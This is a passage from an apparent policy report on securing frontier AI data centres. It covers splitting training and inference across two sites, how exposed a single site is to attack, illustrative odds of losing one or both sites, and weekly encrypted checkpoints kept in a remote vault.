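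The company could train at the secured site and use the other one for experiments or for answering customers' queries. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* says that training once dominated spending on computing, but that inference and continuing research appear to take a growing share. Only finished models would have to travel between the two sites, and couriers can carry those easily. The copy at the second site would still need protection, because a thief would otherwise target it instead.

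Concentrating computing at one site also makes physical attack more attractive. Help Net Security describes direct strikes and cyber operations as ways to weaken a rival's AI sites, and American Security Project wants more data centres partly for redundancy. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has an independent 2% chance of being disabled by an attack during the run. A single-site run then has a 2% chance of losing all its computing. With two sites, the chance of losing at least one rises to 3.96%, but the chance of losing both is only 0.04%. If only one is disabled, the remaining site can continue with its own copy of the model.

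A single site can get part of this protection by sending an encrypted checkpoint to a distant vault every week. After an attack, the company would lose at most about a week of training progress, plus the time the latest checkpoint spent in transit. To resume training, it would still have to find replacement chips and a place with enough power to run them.
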